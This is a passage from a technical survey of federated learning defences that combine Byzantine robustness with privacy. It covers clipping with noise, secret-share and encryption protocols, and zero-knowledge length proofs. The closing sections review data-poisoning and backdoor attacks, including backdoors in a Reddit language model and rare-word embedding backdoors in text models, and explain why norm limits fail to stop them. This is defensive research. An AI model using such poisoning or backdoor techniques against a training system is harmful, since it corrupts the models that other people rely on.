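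That limit is hard to choose because the better value depends on the attack, which the server cannot know in advance. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, with $\varepsilon=4$ and no attackers, accuracy was about 62 percent with either $C=0.5$ or $C=2$. When 20 percent of clients used the Fall of Empires attack, accuracy fell to 6.0 percent with $C=0.5$ and 43.6 percent with $C=2$. Under an attack designed to stay closer to honest updates, $C=0.5$ did better, with 55.4 percent accuracy compared with 47.7 percent.

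Gu and colleagues ran these tests without the cryptography. The cryptography adds computation but does not change the result. Each client's computation grows with the product of the number of clients, the number of malicious clients and the number of parameters. For 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and a million parameters, this product is a billion.

### RAIN and noisy signs

*RAIN* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets clients add the noise and instead changes the robust rule. Each client clips its gradient, adds noise, and keeps only the sign of each entry. It then splits the resulting vector of +1s and −1s into shares for two servers that must not collude. The servers shuffle the vectors and, still working on shares, compute how many signs in each vector differ from those of a reference gradient computed from about 100 public examples. A client's weight is the amount by which its fraction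 of differing signs falls below a threshold, or zero if the fraction is above it. With a threshold of 0.5, clients that differ in 30, 40 and 70 percent of entries get weights in the ratio 2 : 1 : 0.

Existing defences did badly once clients added noise and the servers shuffled their updates. With 20 percent of clients attacking, accuracy under two of these defences, FLAME and FLOD, fell from about 90 percent to below 45 percent. On MNIST, RAIN's accuracy stayed near 80 percent even when 90 percent of clients were malicious. RAIN also required little communication and computation. Each client sent about 25 kilobytes per round on MNIST, and the servers needed less than a second.

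The result with 90 percent attackers depends on the attack. If 90 of 100 clients reversed the same chosen entries in their vectors, while differing from the reference as often as honest clients do, they would outvote the ten honest ones on those entries. Li and colleagues also limit their study to clients with similar data.

RAIN's privacy claims are weaker than they look. Its best reported accuracy on MNIST, 87.6 percent, is for $\varepsilon=10$, which is a weak privacy guarantee. For $\varepsilon=2$, RAIN includes a proof that noise flips fewer than 15 percent of the signs, but the proof assumes entries at least twice as large as the sensitivity. If clipping keeps entries between −1 and 1, replacing a client's data can change an entry by 2, so the proof would need entries of magnitude 4 or more. The paper's condition then requires noise with a standard deviation above 4, which flips the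 signs of even the largest entries at least 40 percent of the time and makes an honest client's vector look almost random.

Both servers also derive the shuffle from a shared seed, so each can work out which vector came from which client. The vectors remain hidden because each server holds only one share, but the shuffle adds no privacy against the servers.

### Robust rules and the curious client

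Clients can also spy on one another. Yue and colleagues study a client that subtracts each new model from the previous one, divides by the step size to get the combined gradient, and inverts that gradient to reconstruct training data. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because every client receives the new model. The attacker can also send false updates to slow training, since gradients usually reveal more about the data while the model is still poor.

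Robust rules can help this attacker because they may themselves slow down training and may exclude honest clients, which leaves fewer updates in the result. Krum is the extreme case because it keeps only one client's update, which the new model then reveals to everyone. A version of Krum that selects one group of three clients would reveal the average of their updates.

In tests with ten clients, Yue and colleagues found that a badly chosen defence could improve the quality of the reconstructed images by 10 to 15 percent. When the attacker only listened, robust rules made reconstruction easier and lowered accuracy. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 82.0 percent to 63.3 percent with the median and 59.2 percent with Krum. But the median made reconstruction harder when the attacker reversed the signs of its updates on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images.

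Noise added by the clients had a similar side effect. During the first 20 rounds, more noise sometimes led to better reconstructions, apparently because it slowed training. This is consistent with differential privacy, which limits what any attack can learn about one record but does not guarantee that more noise will always weaken a particular attack.

The reconstructions were poor in absolute terms. In the first round, the average pixel error was 0.29 on MNIST and 0.33 on Fashion-MNIST. A plain grey image of average brightness would have errors of about 0.31 and 0.35, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual. Some reconstructed images showed recognisable shapes, but these may have come partly from the attacker's pretrained image generator.

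## Running the robust rule on protected individual updates

Averaging updates in groups weakens both robustness and privacy. The alternative is to run the robust rule on each client's separate update without showing those updates to the server. The rule can then keep more of its normal tolerance to Byzantine clients, and the server can receive one large sum of the updates that the rule accepts. This requires much more computation and communication, or trust in someone other than the server.

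Most of these designs avoid the median because secure sorting is slow. Krum and MultiKrum need only the squared distances between updates, which can be computed with additions and multiplications, without comparisons. Each pair of clients has one distance, however long the updates are, and the server can sort the distances in plaintext.

### Distances from secret shares

*Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) introduced BREA, the first single-server system of this kind. Each client splits its update into shares for the other clients, much as SEPIA's participants split their numbers.

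Suppose two clients have updates of 2 and 7, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The first hides its update in the line $2+3x$ and the second in $7+x$. Three clients receive the values of both lines at $x=1$, 2 and 3, which are 5, 8 and 11 for the first line and 8, 9 and 10 for the second. Each of the three subtracts one of its two values from the other and squares the result, giving 9, 1 and 1. The server needs only these three results to find the curve they lie on, $25-20x+4x^2$, whose value at $x=0$ is 25, the squared distance between 2 and 7.

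In a full round, each client first scales its update and randomly rounds every entry up or down so that the expected value does not change. It hides the result in a polynomial of degree $T$, so that $T$ colluding clients learn nothing from their shares. Each client then runs the distance computation for every pair of updates on its shares and sends the results to the server. The server corrects false results, runs MultiKrum and announces which $m$ clients it has selected. Finally, each client adds up its shares of the selected updates, and the server recovers the sum of those updates from the clients' totals.

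With $N$ clients, of which $A$ may be Byzantine and $D$ may drop out, BREA needs

$$N \ge 2A + 1 + \max\{m+2,\; D+2T\}$$

The term $m+2$ comes from MultiKrum, and $D+2T$ comes from correcting false distances. If ten of 100 clients may collude and ten may drop out, BREA withstands 34 Byzantine clients and can hide each selected update in a sum of 29. A group design that hides each update among 29 would have only three groups, and the median of their averages would withstand one Byzantine client.

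So and colleagues tested BREA on MNIST with 40 clients, 12 of them Byzantine. It was about as accurate as federated averaging with no attackers. But the attackers sent random vectors, which are easy to recognise by their distance from the other updates, and all clients had similar data.

BREA requires a lot of communication because each client sends every other client a share as long as its own update. With 40 clients, each sends 39 full-length vectors. With 1,000 clients, each would send 999 and compute 499,500 distances, which takes about 500 billion multiplications per round for a model with a million parameters. ByzSecAgg, a later system by Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues, cuts each update into pieces and hides them all in one shorter polynomial. With 40 clients, ten of them Byzantine and five colluding, this makes the shares up to five times shorter.

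So and colleagues also describe a way to pack $K$ distances into one curve, so that the server receives less data. However, the server then needs $3K+2T-2$ correct results per curve instead of $2T+1$. In their test setting, packing even two distances would have required 42 clients.

### Two leaks in BREA

A Byzantine client could hand out shares that do not lie on one polynomial. To let the others check, each client publishes a commitment to every coefficient, including the update itself. The commitment is a public number raised to the power of that coefficient, modulo a large prime. For example, with 2 as the public number and 23 as the prime, a client with an update of 7 would publish 13, the remainder when $2^7 = 128$ is divided by 23. The protocol by So and colleagues assumes that nobody can recover the exponent from the published number.

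This assumption fails for model updates. After rounding, each entry has a limited number of plausible values, so anyone can compute the power for each value in advance and look up the published powers. In the example, a list of the first few powers of 2 is enough to identify the 7. A larger prime would not prevent this. The commitments therefore expose the updates that the shares are meant to hide, unless each commitment also includes a secret random number.

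Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning*, point out another leak. The server learns the whole curve $25-20x+4x^2$, and the coefficients −20 and 4 also depend on the clients' secrets. The clients can prevent this leak by adding a random curve that is zero at $x=0$. If they add $6x+9x^2$, for instance, the server sees $25-14x+13x^2$, which still gives the correct 25 but hides the −20 and 4. ByzSecAgg includes such a step.

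### Mixing neighbours without revealing them

MultiKrum does poorly on heterogeneous data. Nearest-neighbour mixing helps by first averaging each update with those closest to it. Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, designed a protocol that does this mixing on secret shares of the updates.

It begins like BREA, but the clients verify shares without commitments and add random curves to the distances. The server uses the distances to find the $n-b$ nearest neighbours of each of the $n$ clients, where $b$ is the largest number of Byzantine clients. It must then sum the updates in each neighbourhood without seeing the sums, because if two neighbourhoods differed in one member, subtracting one sum from the other would reveal the difference between two clients' updates. The clients must also not learn who is whose neighbour.

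For each neighbourhood, the clients therefore add the same secret random vector, the padding, to all their shares. The server collects the padded sum by private information retrieval, a technique for fetching data without revealing which data one wants. In a simplified version, two clients each know $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the server wants $a+b$. It asks one client for $3a+5b+7c$ and the other for $4a+6b+7c$, then subtracts the first answer from the second. Each client sees only its own set of random-looking weights, so it can't tell which sum the server wants.

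The server splits each padded sum into new shares and sends them to the clients, which subtract the padding to get shares of the mixed updates. The clients compute the distances between the mixed updates as before, and the server applies Krum or MultiKrum. Krum would normally expose one client's update, but here it returns an average of $n-b$ updates.

The protocol withstands $b$ Byzantine clients and $z$ colluding ones if

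$$n > \max\{3b,\; 2(z+b)\}$$

Because the protocol verifies the shares without commitments, fewer than a third of the clients may be Byzantine. Each client communicates on the order of $dn^2$ data for updates of length $d$, compared with $dn$ in BREA, which is roughly another factor of 40 with 40 clients. The protocol also requires every client to keep the padding secret. If a single client passed it to the server, all the neighbourhood sums would be exposed. Egger and Bitar exclude this by assuming that clients never collude with the server.

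They tested the method on very heterogeneous MNIST data with 40 clients, ten of them Byzantine. The table shows the highest accuracy (%) reached during training, averaged over five runs.

| Rule | A Little Is Enough | Fall of Empires | Reversed signs | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 74.0 | 23.5 | 45.5 | 62.1 |
| MultiKrum, as in BREA | 86.1 | 45.5 | 52.8 | 87.1 |
| Mixing, then Krum | 86.9 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 89.7 |
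| Mixing, then MultiKrum | 86.9 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 89.3 |

Mixing improved Krum greatly, but improved MultiKrum substantially only against the Fall of Empires and reversed-sign attacks. Even in those two cases, the model misclassified about 40 percent of the digits.

Egger and Bitar reduce the overhead by making the updates shorter. All clients derive the same few random directions from a shared seed. Each client moves the model slightly forwards and backwards along each direction, measures how the model's error changes, and shares only these measurements. On MNIST, 64 numbers replaced 7,840 with little effect on accuracy. The same method fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, using only five numbers per client in each of 20,000 rounds. The factor of $n^2$ hardly mattered because there were only 15 clients, three of them Byzantine.

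### What the distances betray

BREA, ByzSecAgg, and Egger and Bitar's protocol all show the server the distances between updates. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2020), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning*, argue that this has little effect on privacy, because distances show only how similar clients are, not what their updates contain. A distance does not show whether two updates differ slightly in every entry or greatly in just one. But similarity can be sensitive too, for example if it shows which hospitals treat the same kinds of patients.

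The distances reveal more when the server also knows the sum. If $d_{jk}$ is the squared distance between the updates of clients $j$ and $k$, and $\bar x$ is the average of the $m$ selected updates, the server can compute

$$\lVert x_j-\bar x\rVert^2 = \frac1m\sum_{k} d_{jk} - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{k<l} d_{kl}$$

with both sums over the selected clients. Suppose their updates are 2, 3 and 7. The average is 4 and the squared distances are 1, 25 and 16, so the first client's squared distance from the average is $26/3 - 42/9 = 4$. A server that suspects this client of having sent either 2 or 5 can rule out 5, whose squared distance from 4 would be 1.

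The same check works for long updates. In Ngo and colleagues' test with two candidate updates, the server compares each candidate's distance from the average with the correct value. Only the true update is likely to match, allowing for small rounding errors. The distances remove the noise that the other clients' updates provide, so adding more clients to the sum does not prevent this.

Sending very short updates makes the protocol practical but also makes its leak more serious. In the RoBERTa test, 15 clients sent five numbers each, or 75 in total. The distances between the updates determine how they lie relative to one another, and the result the server receives fixes their overall position. Only a rotation in five dimensions, which takes ten numbers to describe, and a possible reflection remain unknown.

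Shahul and Harshan (2025), in *FORTA*, go further and let the server reconstruct the whole difference between each pair of updates. FORTA uses real-valued shares to avoid rounding. The decoder then makes small numerical errors, which attackers can imitate, so FORTA also gives worse Krum scores to clients that the decoder often flags. With 30 clients, ten of them Byzantine, this modified Krum was more accurate than ordinary Krum on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

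But the differences, combined with the sum, reveal the updates that the shares were meant to hide. If the updates are 2, 3 and 7, the server knows the differences 2 − 3 = −1 and 2 − 7 = −5 and the sum 12. These add up to 6, which is three times the first client's update, so that update is 2. The server can then use the differences to recover every other update, including those of clients it rejected.

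Real-valued shares also hide less than shares in modular arithmetic, because random noise with a limited spread cannot conceal a number completely. In *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing*, Martínez-Luaña, Gude-Santos and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on this leakage for their real-valued shares, which they combine with existing robust rules. These shares let clients approximate functions other than polynomials.

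### Trust scores instead of distances

Xia and colleagues avoid revealing distances by comparing each update with one that the server computes from a small set of its own data. They build on FLTrust, an earlier rule that scales all updates to the same length and weights each by the cosine of its angle to the server's update. An update with a cosine of 0.6 gets a weight of 0.6, and any update with a negative cosine, which points away from the server's, gets 0.

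Setting negative values to zero requires a comparison, so Xia and colleagues replace this step with a polynomial, which the clients can evaluate on shares. A polynomial only approximates the original rule. For example, $(x+x^2)/2$ would give weights of 0.48 and −0.08. The result is a weighted sum divided by the total weight. The clients multiply both by the same secret random number, so the server learns only the quotient, even if it colludes with up to $t$ clients.

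In their first system, ByITFL, each client's communication grows with the cube of the number of clients. Using a polynomial of higher degree also reduces the number of Byzantine clients the system can tolerate. With 40 clients, five of them colluding, and a polynomial of degree 4, it can tolerate only four Byzantine clients.

Their second system, LoByITFL, reduces the communication to the order of BREA's by relying on a trusted third party before training. This party hands out shares of Beaver triples, each of which consists of two random numbers and their product. To multiply the hidden numbers 3 and 4 with the triple 5, 2 and 10, the clients reveal only the differences 3 − 5 = −2 and 4 − 2 = 2. The product is then

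$$(-2)\cdot 2 + (-2)\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 5 + 10 = 12$$

where the second 2 in the second term, the 5 and the 10 come from the triple and stay hidden. Each client can compute its share of this total using only addition and multiplication by known numbers.

In the same setting with 40 clients, LoByITFL's protocol still works when 34 are Byzantine. As with Zeno++, the server's own data make an honest majority unnecessary. However, the convergence proof assumes that the server's data and every client's data come from the same distribution, so it does not cover clients with heterogeneous data.

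### Two servers that do not collude

He et al. move the work from the clients to two servers. Each client splits its update into two random-looking vectors, called shares, that add up to the update, and sends one to each server. Each server subtracts its shares to get shares of the differences between updates, and the two servers then use Beaver triples to compute the squared distances. Only the second server obtains the distances. It runs Krum or another distance-based rule on them and secret-shares the resulting weights with the first server. Together the servers compute the weighted sum, which only the first server obtains. The result is identical to running the robust rule on unprotected updates.

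This is far easier for clients than BREA. A client uploads two vectors instead of one, never communicates with other clients, and can drop out without affecting the other clients' masks. In a simulation with five clients and a model of 1.2 million parameters, the privacy protection added little time and Krum added a moderate amount. But five clients form only ten pairs. A hundred clients would form 4,950, and computing each pair's distance separately would take about six billion secure multiplications per round.

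The two servers must not collude, since adding their vectors would reveal every update. The second server must also not learn the average, which it could combine with the distances. But the first server sends the average to all clients, and any of them could pass it on to the second server.

### Encrypted trimmed means and medians

Homomorphic encryption lets a single server compute the robust aggregate without seeing the updates or the result. In SABLE, a system by Choffrut and colleagues, the clients share a decryption key that the server does not have. They send encrypted updates, and the server returns an encrypted trimmed sum for them to decrypt.

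Since the server cannot see the outcome of any comparison, it compares every pair and ranks each value by how many others it exceeds. For the values 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9, the ranks are 0 to 4. To drop the lowest and highest values, the server converts these ranks into the weights 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0, multiplies each value by its weight, and adds the products to get 11. All these numbers remain encrypted, and the clients divide by three after decryption. For the median, the server gives a weight of 1 only to the middle rank, which takes the same time.

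Each comparison is a polynomial that gives the right answer only for a limited range of numbers, so comparisons run faster on shorter numbers. SABLE clips each entry and keeps only two to four bits. The server can also process many entries in parallel. The table shows the time for one aggregation.

| Dataset | Parameters | Clients | Bits per entry | One core | 64 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
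| MNIST | 79,510 | 15 | 2 | 17.3 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 431,080 | 15 | 3 | 145 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 712,854 | 9 | 4 | 125 minutes | 2.0 minutes |

At these speeds, the 2,000 rounds of training on CIFAR-10 would take nearly three days with 64 cores and almost six months with one. To save time, the server can aggregate a random selection of $2f+1$ clients when at most $f$ are Byzantine, since most of those selected will still be honest. With $f=2$, the server uses five of the nine clients, and aggregation takes 39 seconds instead of two minutes. However, this weakens the guarantee, because the smallest possible robustness coefficient, $f/(n-2f)$, rises from 0.4 to 2.

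The low precision did little harm, even under the attacks Fall of Empires and "A Little Is Enough". Under an attack with false labels on CIFAR-10, SABLE was more accurate than the unencrypted trimmed mean with 32-bit numbers, perhaps because rounding brought the honest updates closer together. SABLE's results contradict Egger and Bitar, who write that the trimmed mean "cannot be made private".

The encrypted updates are large. Choffrut and colleagues report 5 kilobytes per client per round for MNIST and 88 kilobytes for CIFAR-10, but the unit must be larger, probably megabytes, because 79,510 two-bit entries already take up 20 kilobytes without encryption.

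SABLE also assumes that Byzantine clients encrypt valid numbers and never collude with the server. A client that encrypted a number outside the permitted range could disrupt the comparisons. Because all clients hold the same key, a single colluding client could let the server decrypt everything.

Rahulamathavan, Herath and colleagues (2023), in *FheFL*, avoid both the shared key and the comparisons. Each client encrypts with its own key, and the server can decrypt only sums over all clients. The robust rule gives smaller weights to longer updates. With $U$ clients and squared lengths $d_u$, the weight of client $u$ is

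$$p_u = \frac{1}{U-1}\left(1-\frac{d_u}{\sum_j d_j}\right)$$

This works against one attacker but not against two. If nine clients send 1 and one sends 1,000, the attacker's weight is about one in a million and the result is 1.001. If eight clients send 1 and two send 1,000, each attacker accounts for only about half of the total squared length, so their weights are about 0.056 each and the result is 112. Larger malicious updates would move the result further.

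The tests did not reveal this because the attackers only trained on false labels. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, FheFL reached 84.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.5 percent for the median and 69.1 percent for Krum. Rahulamathavan and colleagues ran these tests without encryption. Encryption lowered accuracy by a further 2.7 points with 100 clients, or 6.5 points with faster settings.

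FheFL also encrypts only about 4,000 to 8,000 entries, mostly from the first layers of the model. The CIFAR-10 model has 579,402 entries. Encrypting the first layers stopped one reconstruction attack, but other attacks start from the last layer, which the server can still read.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, like the one that holds FedBuff's buffer, could run any of these rules without special mathematics. Clients first check a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the program it is running. They then send encrypted updates to the environment, which decrypts them, computes the median or Krum, and releases only the result. Their privacy depends on the manufacturer being trustworthy and on the environment having no flaws that would let the operator see the updates.

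The limited memory of such environments need not rule out large models, because the program can compute a median for one block of coordinates at a time and add up the distances for Krum in the same way. A subtler problem is that the operator may be able to see which parts of memory the program uses. With an ordinary sorting program, this pattern could reveal the order of the clients' values, so the program would need to sort in a fixed sequence of steps, as in secure computation. Robust rules designed for such hardware already exist, and Martínez-Luaña and colleagues mention one for Intel's SGX.

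### Comparison with group designs

Designs that work on individual updates suit a few dozen institutions better than thousands of phones. BREA tolerates more Byzantine clients than SHARE does with groups of 3, and the sum it reveals covers more clients. However, each client's traffic grows with the total number of clients in BREA but not in SHARE.

The table compares the main designs. BREA, FORTA and the two-server design have the same limits as Krum or MultiKrum, and these limits become stricter if clients also collude or drop out.

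| Design | Main trust assumption | Byzantine share withstood | What the server learns | Main cost | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREA | Server and clients do not collude | Below 1/2 | Sum of selected updates, all distances; commitments expose updates | One full-length share per other client | 40 clients, 12 Byzantine |
| Egger and Bitar | Server and clients do not collude | Below 1/3 | Average of mixed updates, all distances | Order of $dn^2$ per client | 40 clients, 10 Byzantine |
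| FORTA | Server and clients do not collude | Below 1/2 | Every update, by calculation | Full-length differences for all pairs | 30 clients, 10 Byzantine |
| He and colleagues | Two servers do not collude | Below 1/2 with Krum | One server learns distances, the other the result | Two vectors per client, secure multiplication between servers | 5 clients, timing only |
| SABLE | No client gives the server the key | Below 1/2 | Nothing about the updates | 2 minutes per step on 64 cores for 712,854 parameters | 15 clients, 7 Byzantine |
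| FheFL | At least two clients do not collude with the server | Two attackers can control the result | Weighted sum, all unencrypted entries | 2.7 points of accuracy, with few entries encrypted | 100 clients, 20 malicious, without encryption |
| SHARE, groups of 3 with a median | No two members of a group collude with the server | Below 1/6 | Sum of each group | One masked update per grouping | 60 clients, 12 malicious |
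| SAFELearning | Server follows the protocol | About 3% in tests with 27 groups | Leading digits of group sums, exact total | 1.33 megabytes per client for 100,000 parameters | 1,000 clients |

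## Limiting what each client can add to the sum

Running a robust rule on hidden updates takes a lot of computing resources, mainly because the rule has to compare the updates with one another. A less demanding approach keeps the plain sum and limits the length, or norm, of each update. The limit applies to each update separately, so the server can still receive a single sum over all the clients.

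### What a length limit guarantees

Suppose no update may be longer than $C$, and $q$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. Let $x_i$ be the update that client $i$ would have sent if it were honest, and $x_i'$ the one it actually sends. The two differ only for the set $M$ of malicious clients, and two vectors of length at most $C$ are at most $2C$ apart. The mean therefore moves by at most

$$\Big\lVert \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i'-x_i)\Big\rVert \le \frac1n\sum_{i\in M}\big(\lVert x_i'\rVert+\lVert x_i\rVert\big)\le\frac{2qC}{n}$$

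In the earlier example, four honest clients sent 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the fifth sent −512 to bring the mean to −100. With $C=5$, the most negative update the fifth client can send is −5, which gives a mean of 1.4. If it had honestly sent 5, the mean would have been 3.4. The difference is 2, the maximum the formula gives for one malicious client in five.

This guarantee holds even without an honest majority, and the possible damage grows only in proportion to $q$. It also suits heterogeneous data, since an honest update that points in an unusual direction still counts in full if it is short enough. But the attackers' influence does not shrink when honest clients agree. If all four honest clients sent 3, the median would be 3 whatever the fifth client did, while the mean could still fall to 1.4. The guarantee also covers only one round, and over $T$ rounds the shifts can add up to $2qCT/n$.

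### Proving a length without showing the update

Honest clients can clip their own updates, but a malicious client can skip this step. The server cannot check an update's length because the masks hide it. Each client therefore has to prove that its hidden update is within the limit, using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

The client first commits to its numbers, so that it cannot change them later. A Pedersen commitment avoids the leak in BREA's commitments by including a secret random number $r$. With the public numbers 2 and 3 and arithmetic modulo 23, the commitment to $x$ is $2^x3^r$. A client that commits to 7 with $r=4$ publishes $13 \cdot 12 = 156 \equiv 18$. The commitment to 2 with $r=6$ is also 18, so publishing 18 does not reveal the 7. To switch values, the client would have to know which power of 3 equals 2.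 Finding that power is easy modulo 23 but infeasible in the much larger groups that real systems use.

Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values. Many statements therefore reduce to showing that some combination of commitments hides 0. Suppose that combination is 12, which is $3^4$, and only the client knows the exponent 4. The proof has three steps:

1. The client picks a random number, say 5, and sends $3^5 = 13$.
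2. The server replies with a random challenge, say 2.
3. The client multiplies its secret by the challenge, adds its random number, and sends $4\cdot2+5=13$, or 2. (Exponents repeat after 11.)

The server checks that $3^2$ equals $12^2\cdot13$ modulo 23, and both are 9. A client that could answer two different challenges after the same first step could compute the secret exponent from the two answers, so a client that doesn't know the exponent can answer at most one. In a real system, its chance of receiving that one challenge is negligible. The server learns nothing about the exponent because the random 5 hides it. In practice, a hash of the first message usually replaces the server's challenge, so the client can send the whole proof at once.

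To prove that a hidden 10 lies between 0 and 15, the client can commit to its binary digits, 1, 0, 1 and 0. It then proves that each digit $b$ satisfies $b(1-b)=0$, and that $8+2$ minus the hidden number is 0. This is called a range proof. Bulletproofs, a widely used proof system, combines many range proofs into one short proof.

### RoFL

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) adds such proofs to secure aggregation. Each client commits to every entry of its update, using its masks as the random exponents. The server multiplies the commitments from all clients, removes the combined mask in the usual way, and recovers the sum.

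RoFL supports two kinds of limit. The simpler one restricts each entry separately and needs one range proof per entry. It is much looser, because an update with 262,144 entries, all at the limit, has a length 512 times that limit. To limit the length to $C$, the client also commits to the square of every entry and proves that the squares add up to at most $C^2$. It must still prove that each entry is small, because the sum is computed in modular arithmetic and a large total could wrap around to a small one. Modulo 101, for example, the update (10, 1) would appear to have length zero, since $10^2+1^2=101$.

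For updates with 262,000 entries, a client needed about two and a half minutes on a strong machine and eight or more on a weak one. It sent 75 megabytes to prove the length, 72 times the size of the unprotected update. The server needed about 20 seconds to check each client.

Lycklama and colleagues reduce the computation for the entry limit by checking only a random sample of entries, which the server chooses after the clients have committed to their updates. This cut a client's time from 154 to 9 seconds. If an attack needs at least 0.5 percent of the entries to exceed the limit, as they assume, checking about 3,700 entries misses a malicious update once in 100 million times. But a client that puts an enormous number in a single entry would escape the check about 98.6 percent of the time, and the guarantee on the mean would no longer hold.

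Lycklama and colleagues write that the server discards an update whose proof fails. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) objects that the server has to abort the round, because the masks cancel only if every update is included. The server could in principle treat the client as a dropout if it checked the proofs before removing the masks. But a client can also prove a valid update and then supply false information about its masks. RoFL detects that the total is wrong and aborts the round, so one malicious client can keep disrupting training.

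### EIFFeL

EIFFeL removes invalid updates and completes the round with the rest. As in BREA, each client splits its update into shares for all the other clients, who also check its proof that the update is valid. EIFFeL tolerates up to about a third of the clients being malicious, and the server cannot learn an individual update even if it deviates arbitrarily from the protocol.

The proof lets the clients check thousands of hidden multiplications at once. Suppose the update is (3, 4), and the client has to show that the squares of its entries are 9 and 16. The line $f(x)=x+2$ has the values 3 and 4 at $x=1$ and 2, and the curve $h(x)=(x+2)^2$ has the values 9 and 16 at the same points. The client gives the other clients shares of $h$, and they compute shares of $f$ themselves. They test one random point, such as $x=5$, where $f$ is 7 and $h$ should be 49. A false $h$ could match $f^2$ at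 no more than two points. With the large numbers that EIFFeL uses, a false proof passes about once in a trillion attempts.

This method works for any check with public settings that uses only additions and multiplications. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested a length limit, as well as Zeno++ and two other rules that compare an update with a reference. Unlike a length limit, these three rules can reject a short update that points in a harmful direction.

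With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, a round took 2.4 seconds for updates of 1,000 entries. For 10,000 entries, it took 20.5 seconds and each client transferred 132 megabytes. Real models are larger, so Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compressed the updates by random projection. Compressing 273,000 entries to 10,000 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 7 percentage points.

### ACORN

*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) greatly reduces the traffic by having each client commit to its whole update with a single 256-bit number. It also uses a different range proof. An integer $x$ lies between 0 and $t-1$ exactly when $4x(t-1-x)+1$ is positive, and whenever this expression is positive, it is a sum of three squares. For $x=10$ and $t=16$, the result is $201 = 14^2+2^2+1^2$. For $x=17$ it is −135, which cannot be a sum of squares. The client therefore only needs to prove that it knows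 three integers whose squares add up to the result. A second, looser proof ensures that none of the calculations wraps around.

The ACORN-detect version aborts the round if a client cheats, while the ACORN-robust version finds and excludes the cheaters. In ACORN-robust, two clients that share a mask must both commit to it, and a mismatch shows the server that one of them is lying. Because two malicious partners could cover for each other, clients commit before they know their partners, and the exclusion takes several rounds of messages. ACORN-robust also assumes that the server follows the protocol.

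Bell and colleagues compared how much data each client sends when 5 percent of clients may be malicious. They extrapolated the largest figure for EIFFeL and calculated the amount for ACORN-robust without running it.

| System | Effect of a cheating client | 100 clients, 10,000 entries | 1,000 clients, 262,144 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks without proofs | False update enters the sum | 45 KB | 1.03 MB |
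| RoFL | Round aborts | Over 2 MB | Over 51 MB |
| EIFFeL | Update removed | 94 MB | 240 GB |
| ACORN-detect | Round aborts | 47 KB | 1.03 MB |
| ACORN-robust | Update removed | 365 KB | 1.35 MB |

The proofs still require substantial computation. For a vector with 262,144 entries of 16 bits each, an ACORN-detect client took 76 seconds on a laptop and about three times as long on a phone. The server checked 500 clients in under two and a half minutes, whereas RoFL's server, at 20 seconds per client, would take nearly three hours.

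### Newer systems

*Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also excludes cheating clients, but it needs only a third to a quarter as many rounds of messages as ACORN-robust, with similar computation. This matters for phones, which may disconnect at any time.

Other designs check more than a maximum length. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), each client proves that its model is close, in both distance and direction, to one the server trained on clean data. This excludes more attacks but, like Zeno++, requires the server to hold representative data. The systems by Xia and colleagues check, on secret shares, that every update has the same prescribed length, so that a client cannot gain influence by skipping the scaling step.

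### Whether the limit stops real attacks

These proofs are useful only if a length limit protects the model. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) found encouraging evidence that it does in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* They trained a model on digits written by 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. One attacker took part in every round and tried to make the model read certain people's sevens as ones. Most honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, even though the attacker knew the limit. A limit of 5 was too loose unless the server also added a little noise.

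Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, reached a similar conclusion about attacks that simply reduce accuracy. Bell and colleagues quote their finding that a norm limit is "enough to protect production FL against untargeted poisoning". (FL stands for federated learning.)

Other results were less favourable. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor survived clipping and noise if the attacker controlled at least 5 percent of the clients in a round. Stricter settings stopped it but greatly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that backdoors in a Reddit language model still had 60 to 70 percent accuracy despite a limit on updates.

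Lycklama and colleagues explain much of this disagreement by the difference between common and rare inputs. To change how a model treats common inputs, such as ordinary sevens, an attacker has to outweigh the honest clients that keep training it on the correct answer. With a suitable limit, one attacker in every round never achieved more than 10 percent success. Few honest clients have examples of rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style, so little corrects the attacker's changes. A backdoor for these sevens reached 50 percent success after 75 rounds. One that made the model classify a particular airline's planes as trucks took 500 rounds.

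The limit stopped every attack confined to a single round, so both attacks on rare inputs needed repeated participation. An attacker that participates repeatedly does not need to falsify its update, because training honestly on mislabelled examples also worked. No proof about the update's length can prevent this, because the update is valid, and a limit tight enough to block it would also stop the model from learning unusual but correct examples.

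Text models have the same weakness. The attack in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) changes only the model's representations of rare words. Clipping slowed the attack, but the backdoor eventually worked almost as well as it did without clipping.

### Attacks that add up over many rounds

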